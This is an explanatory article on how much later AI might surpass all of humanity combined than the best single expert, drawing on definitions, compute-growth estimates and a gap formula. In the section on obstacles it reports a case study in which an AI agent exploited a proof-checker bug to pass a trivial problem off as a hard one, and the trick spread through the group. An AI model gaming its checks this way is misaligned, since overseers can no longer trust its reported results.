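# How much later superintelligence arrives if it must beat all of humanity and not only the top expert

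## What it means to beat the best expert, and to beat all of humanity

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI that outdoes humans in nearly every kind of mental work. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine in 1965 and called it "ultraintelligent". His definition, which *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces, compares the machine with "any man however clever", that is, with one person at a time. Many later writers have kept that comparison and call an AI superintelligent once it beats the best human expert in every field. Others require it to outperform human civilization as a whole, whose billions of people divide up the work, correct one another's mistakes and build on what earlier generations wrote down.

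AI could beat the best human expert long before it beats all of humanity. An AI that matched the best living virologist would not necessarily match all virologists together, let alone all of science. Few people have tried to estimate the gap directly. It depends on how many copies of an expert-level AI the world's computers can run, how fast AI keeps improving after it reaches expert level, and what "all of humanity" means. The gap could be close to zero if computers are plentiful and the definition is loose. It could last for years under a strict definition that lets humanity use its own AI tools, and AI might never meet that standard.

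Elon Musk is one of the few public figures to have predicted dates for both events. According to NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026), he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, and smarter than all of humanity collectively by 2030 or 2031, roughly three to five years later. However, these dates come from a panel discussion, and the remarks that NDTV printed don't define "smarter" or "collectively".

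### The two bars and the words around them

AI passes the *expert bar* when it is at least as good as the best human expert at virtually all cognitive tasks. It passes the *humanity bar* when it outperforms all of humanity working together, as of a stated year and with stated tools. The *gap* is the time between these two events.

A system that meets the expert bar would be a better all-rounder than anyone who has ever lived, because the best chess player, the best tax lawyer and the best organic chemist are three different people, and it must equal each of them. In each field, though, a single running copy would still do the work of only one top expert.

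Writers on superintelligence often switch between comparing it with the best human expert and comparing it with all of humanity. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes the literature for using its main terms interchangeably, yet the same passage describes superintelligence first as an intellect far superior to "humanity" and a few lines later as one far beyond "the best human brains". Nick Bostrom (2009) made the comparison with the best human brains in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book. The book's definition, as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), refers only to exceeding "the cognitive performance of humans", which could mean either comparison.

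Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Authors also differ on how capable it must be. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, defines AGI as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An AI would reach that level before it surpassed the best expert, so an estimate of the time from AGI to ASI, as the report defines them, covers a longer period than the gap between beating the best expert and beating all of humanity.

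*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Authors choose different start and end points for it, so two takeoff figures may not be comparable, and neither necessarily equals the gap between AI beating the best expert and beating all of humanity.

Developers create a modern AI model through training, a long and expensive computation that produces a large file of numbers. Any sufficiently powerful computer can run that file, and many computers can run it at once. Each running instance is a *copy*. A company that has trained one expert-level model can start as many copies as its chips allow, whereas a top surgeon or physicist takes decades to train and can't be duplicated. Bostrom noted in his essay that each new copy starts with all the knowledge of its predecessors. Genewein and colleagues add that a copy can also carry over an earlier instance's memory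 of what happened while it was running.

The *expert-equivalent* is a unit for comparing many AI copies with many people. One expert-equivalent is the amount of AI work equal to what one top human expert does in the same time. A copy that does ten hours of a top expert's work in one hour, at the same quality, counts as ten expert-equivalents.

How many copies can run depends on *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three yearly rates. Each year, hardware delivers about 1.5 times more computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms need about a third as much computation to reach a given performance. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. The estimate describes recent trends in inputs and doesn't directly measure the gap,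 but it allows a rough conversion. If the number of copies were the only obstacle, and AI had to do a thousand times more work to get from the expert bar to the humanity bar, three years of growth at that rate would be enough.

This conversion could be wrong for several reasons. Genewein and colleagues stress that each of the three rates is uncertain, that more advanced models may need much more computation per copy, and that a large share of the new computing power may go to AI research and simulations instead of running copies. Growth could also speed up if AI improved its own software at an accelerating pace without needing more chips, which is called a *software intelligence explosion*.

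### Bostrom's curve from human level to strong superintelligence

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares AI with both an individual human and civilization on one chart. He plots the ability of the most advanced AI system against time and marks four milestones as it rises.

- The human baseline is the intellectual ability of a representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids available in developed countries.
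- The crossover is the point after which the system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work and no longer from the work of others.
- The civilization baseline is the combined intellectual ability of all of humanity.
- Strong superintelligence is a level vastly above that combined ability.

Bostrom fixes the human and civilization baselines at their levels around the year he was writing, even if people become more capable later. Takeoff starts when the system reaches the human baseline and ends when it reaches strong superintelligence.

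The civilization baseline is a version of the humanity bar that compares a single AI system with humanity as of 2014. The human baseline refers to a representative adult, so it is lower than the expert bar. A takeoff in Bostrom's sense therefore starts before AI passes the expert bar and ends after it passes the humanity bar, so its length is an upper limit on the time between passing the two bars.

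Bostrom sorts takeoffs by duration. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In a fast takeoff, the gap between beating the best expert and beating all of humanity could therefore be a few days at most. In a slow one, it could be anything from almost nothing to many decades, because the categories cover only the total duration, not the length of each stage. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable but did not rule it out.

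He starts from the premise that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Before the crossover, most of the effort comes from the developers and the wider research community. After it, each gain in the system's ability adds noticeably to the effort behind the next gain.

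A worked example in the book assumes that outside effort is constant and that the system doubles in capacity every 18 months. At the crossover, the system's own effort has grown to equal the outside effort, and the two add together. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold increase takes just under 18 months. Without the system's own contribution, a thousandfold increase would take about ten doublings of 18 months each, or 15 years. If, purely for illustration, the humanity bar were a thousand times higher than the expert bar on this scale, the gap would be about a year and a half with the crossover at the expert bar, and about 15 years with the crossover no earlier than the humanity bar.

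Bostrom offered his growth equations for illustration only and said that many other trajectories were possible. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on his book, also treats the shape of the curve as an example rather than a prediction. The post does not accept the argument for a quick takeoff. It identifies the most controversial step as the claim that either the system will grow explosively before the crossover or the crossover will be near.

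The post uses Google to show why the crossover might be far off. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its employees spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours on searches, so they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times faster. A company gets strong feedback only when its own products supply most of what it needs for its work. AI that writes code and designs experiments is closer to that condition than a search engine is, but Bostrom's chapter has no measurements of how close.

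### Four choices that fix the humanity bar

"All of humanity working together" leaves four questions open, and the answer to each can affect when AI passes the humanity bar.

Humanity's performance can mean the total amount of work that people do or the hardest problem that they can solve. If total work counts, AI passes humanity in mathematics once enough copies of an expert-level system run at the same time to produce and check more mathematics in a year than all human mathematicians do. If the hardest problem counts, AI must prove something that all those mathematicians could not prove by pooling their efforts. More copies with the same ability may not help much with that, because large groups do best on problems that split into parts. Bostrom made the point with literature, arguing that an office building full of hacks could not write *In Search of Lost Time*, as one genius did.

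Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* makes this choice precise by defining a "(t,n)-AGI" as a system that beats any group of n humans working together on a task for time t. By superintelligence he typically means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which must do better on a task than the whole human population could in one year. This sets the bar by the hardest problems humanity can solve, but with a deadline. The deadline matters because a problem that nobody can solve in a year may be solved in twenty.

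The comparison also depends on whether humanity may use AI tools. All the world's grandmasters, conferring over one board without a computer, would lose to a modern chess program. If they had the same program, they could always play the move it recommends, so it would have no advantage over them. Genewein and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, humans could match ASI on any task by first inventing ASI and then giving it the task. To rule this out, they allow their hypothetical human teams only the technology of 2010. They also consider defining ASI as a system that performs no better with the help of a large group of humans than it does alone. The chess program would meet that test if the grandmasters had nothing to add to its moves. Genewein and colleagues judge that this definition could set the bar quite a bit higher, since people who use AI keep getting more capable, and they do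 not adopt it.

The reference year matters even if humans have no AI tools. Suppose an AI in 2030 designs treatments for inherited diseases. It would have a large advantage over the humanity of 2010, because biologists only turned the CRISPR system of bacteria into a programmable gene-editing tool in 2012. It would not have that advantage over the humanity of 2030, which has had the tool for years. Requiring an AI to beat present humanity, rather than the humanity of a fixed year such as 2010, therefore gives a later date for superintelligence, or at best the same one, as long as humanity does not lose abilities it once had.

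The definition must also specify whether one AI system has to beat humanity or whether all AIs can do it together. The two would differ if three companies each had an AI running as a million copies, and one outperformed all human effort in medicine, another in engineering, and the third in law and administration. Together the AIs would outperform humanity in all of those fields, but no single system would. Bostrom's chart plots one system. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, which covers copies but leaves open whether rival models from different developers can be counted together. At Davos, Musk said just "AI", which could mean either.

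According to *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, Bostrom makes this choice in the strictest way when he defines a "superpower". A system has a superpower in some area only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. If the rest of civilization includes the other companies' AIs, the three systems in the example might all lack a superpower, even in their best fields.

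A forecaster who counts total work and compares all AIs combined with humanity as it was in an early year, without AI, has chosen the easier test on at least three of the four questions. Total work may not be the easier test, since a few copies might solve the hardest problem long before there were enough of them to outproduce everybody. Two forecasters who answer these questions differently can give dates many years apart for AI "smarter than humanity" even if they agree on how AI will develop.

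### Definitions by margin and by team

A *margin definition* sets superintelligence at a fixed distance above the best human, without reference to humanity's combined ability. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* reprints one from the philosopher David Chalmers. He used "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for AI at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, uses a milder margin. It requires performance across all cognitive domains that is either better than that of all humans "by a significant margin" or the best possible. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also defines superintelligence by its distance above the best humans.

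A definition that requires beating the best expert by a modest margin sets a bar between the two. A system somewhat better than the best chemist has passed the expert bar but may still produce less chemistry than the whole profession. A huge margin could exceed the humanity bar, at least if the measure is the hardest problem a system can solve. No number of cooperating mice could do what one mathematician does, and if AI++ is as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, eight billion people working together might not match it. A forecast date for a margin definition therefore falls after the expert bar, and the size of the margin determines whether it falls before or after the humanity bar.

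Some definitions use a statistical margin over teams. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) reserves its top level for AI that surpasses "expert ensembles", meaning groups of experts under the same constraints, in every family of tasks tested. For each family one takes the average lead of the AI over the experts and divides it by the standard error of that lead:

m = (AI's average quality − experts' average quality) / standard error of the difference

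The AI clears a family when m reaches a threshold such as 2, which corresponds to about 95% confidence. The lead needed to reach that threshold can be small, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. With 10,000 tasks in a family, an average lead of one fiftieth of a standard deviation is enough. An AI could therefore meet this part of the definition while being only barely better than the teams. The scale also has other requirements, including sustained self-improvement.

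*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using humans as the yardstick for AI at all. It proposes judging AI by how quickly it adapts to new tasks, because systems that learn through self-play or large-scale search can surpass human performance without imitating people. That may be good advice about what to build, but it doesn't help estimate when AI will overtake humanity, which requires comparing AI with humans.

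Genewein and colleagues also set a bar between the two, but much closer to beating all of humanity than a margin over one expert would be. They require ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in a whole specialized research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem. The system must also finish in a tenth of the time or less. They note that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, and they place it midway between their definitions of AGI and ASI.

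The difference from Ngo's definition is easier to see in years of labour. Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 expert-years, which an AI ten times as fast has to match within one year. Ngo's eight billion people put in eight billion person-years in that same year. Both definitions require far more than any individual can do, but they differ by a factor of 80,000 in raw labour. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, closing that gap takes almost five years. The true difference is probably smaller, since most of the eight billion are not experts and a group of that size would waste much of its effort on coordination.

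## From one expert-level system to the output of all humanity: copies, speed and quality

An AI that passes the expert bar will probably exist in a great many copies from its first day. Training a modern model takes far more computation than running it, so a developer that has just finished training already has the chips for a large workforce. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper that models AI research as an economic process, gives the size of that workforce as a fraction:

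copies = (quality of the algorithms × computing power for running models) / computing power that one copy needs

Copies may also work faster than people. Genewein and colleagues list speed among the advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power, since more computing power can make each step of reasoning quicker or let a copy follow several lines of thought at once. Even a copy that only matches a top expert's hourly output would count as more than four expert-equivalents over a year, because it can work all 8,760 hours while a person in a full-time job works about 2,000.

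Identical copies can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes that experience makes to their weights, which no human team can do. A developer could give one copy many lifetimes of simulated practice in a speciality, then run as many copies of that specialist as the work requires.

### How many copies the chips could run

Holden Karnofsky estimated the size of this workforce in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's report on how much computation human-level AI would require, and he assumed that such a system arrives around 2036. The system could do roughly any intellectual work that a person could do remotely from a computer. Training it would take 10^30 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds,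 or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year each. That workforce would be 5–10% as large as the world's working-age population.

That figure is the starting size of the workforce, not the time it would take to overtake humanity. Karnofsky's system is also somewhat below the expert bar, although he thinks each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist, engineer or trader. He expected the number of copies to rise quickly, because they could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on the same chips.

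*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), an article for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for roughly 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5, the OpenAI model used as the example, probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP to produce one token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, so the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Figures on ChatGPT use pointed to around 20 trillion, and the article's median estimate is 19 trillion.

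The estimate converts tokens into workers in two ways. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI's chips would match about 80 million people. But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person does to finish the same job. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has software tasks with known human completion times, on which GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work. That implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

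Those 7 million workers can only do tasks that GPT-5 can do, and GPT-5 had not passed the expert bar, so the figure is a stand-in for the workforce that an expert-level model might supply. The top of the uncertainty interval is 750 times the bottom, a difference equal to almost three years of tenfold annual growth. Denain and colleagues also describe a cruder method, dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain (10^15 FLOP per second), which gives only about 100,000 workers. With Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 for the brain, the same method gives a little over a million. His estimate of several hundred million is larger mainly because his training run would take about 270 times as much computation as OpenAI's chips for running models could perform in a year.

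*Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes two more guesses. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI takeoff, spoke of running 3 million copies of GPT-5 in parallel and 30 million of GPT-6. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AGI arrives, running at more than ten times human speed soon afterwards.

All of these estimates are for a single developer. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, organizations other than the frontier labs probably use most of the world's AI computing power. If a developer licensed its expert-level model to run on other companies' chips, considerably more copies could run from the start.

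### How fast the workforce grows

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) estimates the growth of AI research effort, defined as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much to research as all the AI systems in use. This is close to a count of expert-equivalents.

The computing power companies have for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a faster model with a better score on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04. The estimate multiplies the two trends, so the number of AI workers grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

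Forethought doesn't assume that this pace will last. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios cover the decade after "parity", when all AI systems together match all human researchers together. In the conservative scenario, power shortages have stopped training runs from getting larger, AI doesn't set off a software intelligence explosion, and AI research effort grows fivefold a year. In the aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold. Both scenarios therefore begin after AI has passed a version of the humanity bar that counts only research. The 25-fold rate may still hold before then, in the years between the expert bar and parity.

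Recent price data suggest growth at least as fast as Forethought's figure. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a September 2026 finding by Luke Emberson and David Roodman that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, measured on five benchmarks in math, science and games. Genewein and colleagues caution that competition between companies also lowers prices. They estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls at least fourfold a year, even without new chips. Multiplying four by 2.5 for new chips gives tenfold growth a year, which matches their estimate for effective compute.

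Several things could slow this growth. In a podcast, Epoch AI researchers Sevilla and Edelman expected growth in the computation behind the largest training runs to slow from about 5 times a year to between 2.5 and 3 times, partly because companies can't keep making the runs longer. That forecast covers only training, but the same companies must buy chips both to train models and to run them. Leading developers have also increased their computing power faster than the world's supply of AI chips has grown, which they can do only until they hold most of that supply. Epoch AI expects their growth will then depend more directly on how many chips the world makes. A growth factor of 3 is a reasonable pessimistic case for a world where chip supply keeps growing but efficiency gains nearly stop.

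### A formula for the gap

Let A be the AI workforce, in expert-equivalents, on the day AI passes the expert bar. Let H be humanity's workforce in the same unit, and g the factor by which the AI workforce grows each year. After T years the AI workforce is A × g^T. It draws level with humanity when g^T = H/A, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

T = ln(H/A) / ln(g)

T is the gap, provided that the humanity bar counts total work and that growth is steady.

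Suppose that H is 1 billion and A is 10 million. H is well below the roughly 5 billion people of working age because most people are not top experts and much of their work is physical. A is close to Epoch AI's median for OpenAI. The AI workforce then has to grow a hundredfold, which takes 2 years at g = 10 and about 4.2 years at g = 3. A tenfold error in either H or A changes the gap by one year at g = 10 and by about two years at g = 3. If the human workforce grew 4% a year, the two-year gap would lengthen by only about two weeks.

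The result changes much more if H covers only research. UNESCO counted the equivalent of 7.8 million full-time researchers in 2013, according to *How many people in the world do research and development?*, which calls the number an undercount because it covers only G20 countries. Ukrainian News' *China leads world in full-time equivalent of R&D personnel* gives 6.354 million R&D personnel for China alone in 2022, almost double the 2012 number, though that category includes more than researchers. Forethought uses roughly ten million researchers worldwide. With H and A both at 10 million, the AI workforce wouldn't have to grow, and AI would outproduce the world's researchers on the day it passed the expert bar.

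The table applies the formula to other starting points. The workforce numbers come from the sources, except for the illustrative 1 billion and 10 million, and the durations are calculated from those numbers. This way of calculating the gap does not appear in any of the sources.

| AI workforce at the expert bar (A) | Humanity's workforce (H) | Gap at g = 3 | Gap at g = 10 | Gap at g = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
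| 10 million, illustrative | 10 million researchers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 million, from Karnofsky | 1 billion | 1.1 years | 0.5 years | 0.4 years |
| 10 million, illustrative | 1 billion | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 400,000, the low end from Denain and colleagues | 1 billion | 7.1 years | 3.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 100,000, an example from Forethought | 8 billion | 10.3 years | 4.9 years | 3.5 years |

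In a Forethought thought experiment, 100,000 AI researchers at human expert level overtake all ten million human researchers and then all 8 billion people alive. At the current growth rate of 25-fold a year, AI would pass the researchers after about 1.4 years and everybody else about two years later. At the conservative scenario's rate of fivefold a year, the first step would take 2.9 years and the second another 4.1.

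The gap also depends on how expensive expert-level AI is when a forecaster counts the expert bar as passed. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if computing costs fall fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion in computation today will cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Suppose the first AI to match the best experts needs so much computation for each problem that the world's chips could support only 1,000 expert-equivalents. Reaching 1 billion would require a millionfold increase, which takes six years at g = 10 and almost 13 at g = 3. A forecaster who counts the bar as passed only once expert-level work is cheap will report a much shorter gap than one who counts the first expensive success, even if both expect AI to overtake humanity in the same year.

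### Quality and speed

The formula assumes that twice as many workers produce twice as much. Economists who study innovation usually assume that output less than doubles, because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. Forethought calls this "stepping on toes". In the model in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the rate of technological progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ, which one calculation sets at three quarters. With that value, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 68%.

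A similar expression can include the quality of the workers:

output = q × N^k

N is the number of workers, and k, between 0 and 1, measures how much extra workers add. The factor q is the quality edge, meaning how many times more a group of AI workers produces than a group of top human experts of the same size. For humanity q is 1, so its output is H^k. The AI workforce matches that when q × N^k = H^k, which means that it needs

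N = H / q^(1/k)

If AI workers are only as good as the experts (q = 1), k drops out and the gap is the same as before, because diminishing returns affect both sides equally. A quality edge shortens the gap. With q = 2 and k = 0.5, q^(1/k) is 4, so AI needs 250 million workers to match a billion experts. In the illustrative case, the gap falls from 2 years to about 1.4 at g = 10, and from 4.2 years to about 2.9 at g = 3. With k = 0.75 it falls less, to 1.6 and 3.4 years. A quality edge shortens the gap more when extra workers add less. At k = 0.25, AI that is twice as good needs only a sixteenth as many workers as there are experts.

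Speed also shortens the gap. Ten million expert-equivalents could mean ten million copies at human speed, or one million copies that each work ten times as fast. The smaller group loses less to duplication and waiting. With k = 0.5, it produces about 3.2 times as much, which cuts the gap in the illustrative case to one year at g = 10 and 2.1 years at g = 3.

An edge of 2 doesn't require a vastly better mind. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, explains how small advantages compound on a complex project. A weak programmer may plan twice as many steps as necessary and take twice as long over each, so the project takes four times as long. Real projects have more than two levels of planning and execution, and someone who is only 15% better at each of five levels is about twice as good overall.

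However, q should be close to 1 on the day that AI passes the expert bar, because passing requires only matching the best expert in each field. It might be somewhat higher at once on problems that span several fields, since a single copy would have the knowledge of a top chemist, a top statistician and a top surgeon, who would otherwise have to coordinate. After that, q depends on how fast developers improve the model. Forethought thinks that counting copies alone underestimates growth, because developers can also use new computing power for fewer but smarter AIs. It notes that in some fields exceptional human researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, even though people differ only modestly in brain size and years of education.

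### Routes to outperforming large groups, and what could block them

Genewein and colleagues measure superintelligence against large groups of experts drawn from the whole human population, or against one person if that person would do better alone than any group. They built on an earlier ranking of AI capability whose top level compares AI with individual experts. They set a higher bar partly because it is unclear whether an AI counts as one system or many.

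They describe four routes from AGI to this standard, which may run in parallel and don't exclude one another.

- Scaling means more computing power, larger models and more data. It can buy extra copies as well as better models. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would fall short of superintelligence.
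- A paradigm shift would be a new kind of algorithm, such as a novel architecture or a different way of training. It could raise quality suddenly, but hardly anyone can predict when.
- Many AGI systems could form a group that acts as one, such as a fully automated company. Human organizations need deep hierarchies because people communicate slowly, whereas an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee.
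- In recursive improvement, AI speeds up AI research. It might write better code and chip designs, produce proofs and tools that later systems learn from, or divide work among specialists more efficiently. In the gap formula this would make g itself grow from year to year.

They give no dates for any of these routes. Their AGI comes before a system that beats the top expert, so even an estimate of the whole transition from AGI to superintelligence would be longer than the gap between beating the top expert and beating all of humanity.

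They also discuss seven possible obstacles, which would affect the formula in different ways. A shortage of money, chips or energy would directly reduce g, as would a deliberate slowdown of AI development by governments or companies after an accident or public backlash.

Three other obstacles would mainly prevent models from improving. High-quality training text may run out later this decade, although AI could generate its own data in simulations. Current kinds of large neural networks may not be enough. AI may also be unable to form concepts that people haven't already formed. If these are the only obstacles, the AI workforce can still grow using existing models, and the gap follows the basic formula with q = 1.

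Developers may run out of ways to test, and therefore to train, systems that are better than any human judge. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a difficult problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents warned the others without being prompted and tried to alert the organizers. A million copies that all pass the same faulty test may therefore add far less than their number suggests.

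Finally, research gets harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping chips improving at the traditional pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But with effective compute growing tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. They conclude that this may be only a minor obstacle, as long as AI becomes useful for research before progress stops for some other reason. Their calculation covers only the thinking part of research, not the time experiments take.

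### Whether many experts can replace a better mind

The main objection to counting workers is that some problems may need a better mind, which no number of expert-level minds could replace. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI trained on as much text as a modern model, but only on science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a system would reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Running a million copies would not help if they all lacked the same concepts.

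*Intermediate Superintelligence* considers a million copies of an AI as gifted as Einstein working on one project. They would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results, and the essay leaves open whether their impact would be transformative or "merely significant". *Intermediate Superintelligence* expects the period in which AI modestly exceeds people to last years, if not decades. That period is close to the gap between beating the top expert and beating all of humanity, but the estimate rests on general reasoning and dates from the time of GPT-4.

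Discoveries also have to come in order. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) examines the "country of geniuses" that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to create in a data centre. AI could do the routine part of science perhaps ten times faster, but each breakthrough depends on understanding the previous one. The paper concludes that the country would work best as a small team of thinkers directing a huge staff that carries out their ideas. The best team size shrinks as the AI agents improve, because the coordination each additional thinker requires outweighs what they contribute.

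Human science offers some support for the objection. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites Kapoor and Narayanan's finding that the number of publications has grown by orders of magnitude over the past century while measures of breakthroughs have flattened. It also reports that researchers who use AI publish about three times as many papers, yet science as a whole covers 4.63% fewer topics. Sevilla and Edelman's conversation includes a related argument that if doubling the number of top researchers brought dramatic gains, it would make sense for societies to give up 10% of the economy to do it, but none do.

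Returns may diminish faster for copies of one model than for people, because the copies tend to think alike. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports an experiment in which each additional AI-written essay added fewer new ideas to a collection than each additional human essay, and the difference widened as the collection grew. In the formula, AI would then have a lower k than humanity. Suppose humanity has k = 0.5 and the AI workforce has k = 0.4, with no difference in quality. To match a billion experts, AI would need about 180 billion workers. Starting from 10 million, that takes 4.25 years at g = 10, more than twice as long as before, and almost 9 years at g = 3. Both values of k are invented, but the example shows that a modest lack of variety could matter more than a large error in the number of copies.

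*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared AI-generated economics papers with human ones to measure where AI falls short. About 71% of the quality difference came from the ideas and 29% from the execution. Only seven AI papers, or 0.8%, beat the median human paper on both. These systems had not passed the expert bar in economics, which requires ideas as good as the best economist's. The results suggest that cheap, competent execution will arrive before good ideas do, and that a workforce of such systems would be much less valuable than its size implies.

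In AI research, extra copies might add almost nothing. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that the scarce resource is computing power for experiments, which a company would have to divert to run artificial researchers. If their ideas are no better than the best human researcher's, the company should run no copies. Copies become worth running only once they are better at predicting which experiments will work. AI would therefore have to surpass the best human researcher in quality before it could shorten the gap by speeding up AI research.

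One reply is that if extra minds hardly help with a task, a single expert or small team does nearly as well as all of humanity. An AI that equals the best expert is then already close to humanity's limit, and a small edge could put it ahead. With k = 0.1, an AI that is twice as good needs about a thousandth of the workers to produce the same output. The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that more copies will solve a problem nobody can solve. It is a weaker reason to expect a long gap between matching the best expert and beating all of humanity, unless humanity's variety gives it an advantage over copies of one model.

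Faster copies also help with discoveries that must come in order. A small team that thinks ten times as fast can work through the same chain of ideas in a tenth of the time, apart from the experiments, some of which don't speed up, such as drug trials in humans. Forethought argues that AI could extract more from existing data, simulate some experiments and plan the rest far more carefully. It still allows for these delays by assuming that a century of progress in a decade would take 10,000 times more research effort, instead of the 1,000 times its basic model suggests. An extra factor of ten would add one year to the gap at g = 10 and about two at g = 3.

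Developers could also create different minds instead of copying one. Forethought points out that AI systems doing research could train for the equivalent of a million years on a field of mathematics that is five years old, or bring expertise in many sciences to one problem. Genewein and colleagues add that even if an inability to form new concepts kept each AI system near human level, large groups of them might still reach superintelligence together. They treat this as an open question because researchers don't yet know how much similar AI systems gain from working together. They attribute much of the gain in human groups to differences among specialists.

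If beating all of humanity means solving the hardest problem, the gap after beating the top expert could last until developers build a model with better ideas or find a way to make copies of the existing model differ usefully from one another.

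## Cases where humanity is overtaken first, or grows more capable along with AI

The estimates so far start on the day AI passes the expert bar and measure how much later it passes the humanity bar. AI could also pass the humanity bar first, which would make the gap negative. The expert bar requires AI to match the best specialist at virtually every task, so a minority of difficult tasks can delay it for years. If the humanity bar counts total work, doing far more of some tasks can make up for complete failure in others. AI might write more software and prove more theorems than everyone alive combined and still be worse than a good manager at running a company.

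### How a total can hide a failure

The table uses invented numbers to compare a human workforce of 1 billion expert-equivalents, divided among five kinds of mental work, with an uneven AI workforce.

| Kind of work | Humanity (million expert-equivalents) | AI (million expert-equivalents) | Does AI match the best expert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50 | 600 | Yes |
| Mathematics | 10 | 200 | Yes |
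| Legal, accounting and office documents | 340 | 700 | Yes |
| Directing research over several years | 200 | 0 | No |
| Managing people and negotiating | 400 | 0 | No |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,500 | |

In one case, AI does 1.5 times as much total work as humanity but still falls short of the top experts in two of five kinds of work. If its workforce has been growing tenfold a year, it passed humanity's total about two months ago. If it needs three more years to match the best managers and research directors, it will have passed humanity's total more than three years before it matches the top experts in every kind of work.

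This result depends on adding up hours of work as if they were interchangeable. Adding up the market value of the work could give a different answer, because the price of software would probably collapse once AI supplied twelve times as much as people do, while good managers would become more valuable. Genewein and colleagues expect that any tasks that still require humans would become economic bottlenecks. If every finished product needs some management, the AI in the table can't finish anything without people.

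Existing systems already produce a lot in a few fields. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, a translation of 500,000 lines of code between programming languages in under two weeks, and nearly a thousand security flaws that AI found in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Such runs are expensive today, but if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for ten years, developers could run more than 8 billion instances of today's models for every one they run now. If progress in quality stalled, AI could surpass humanity in total work without ever passing the expert bar.

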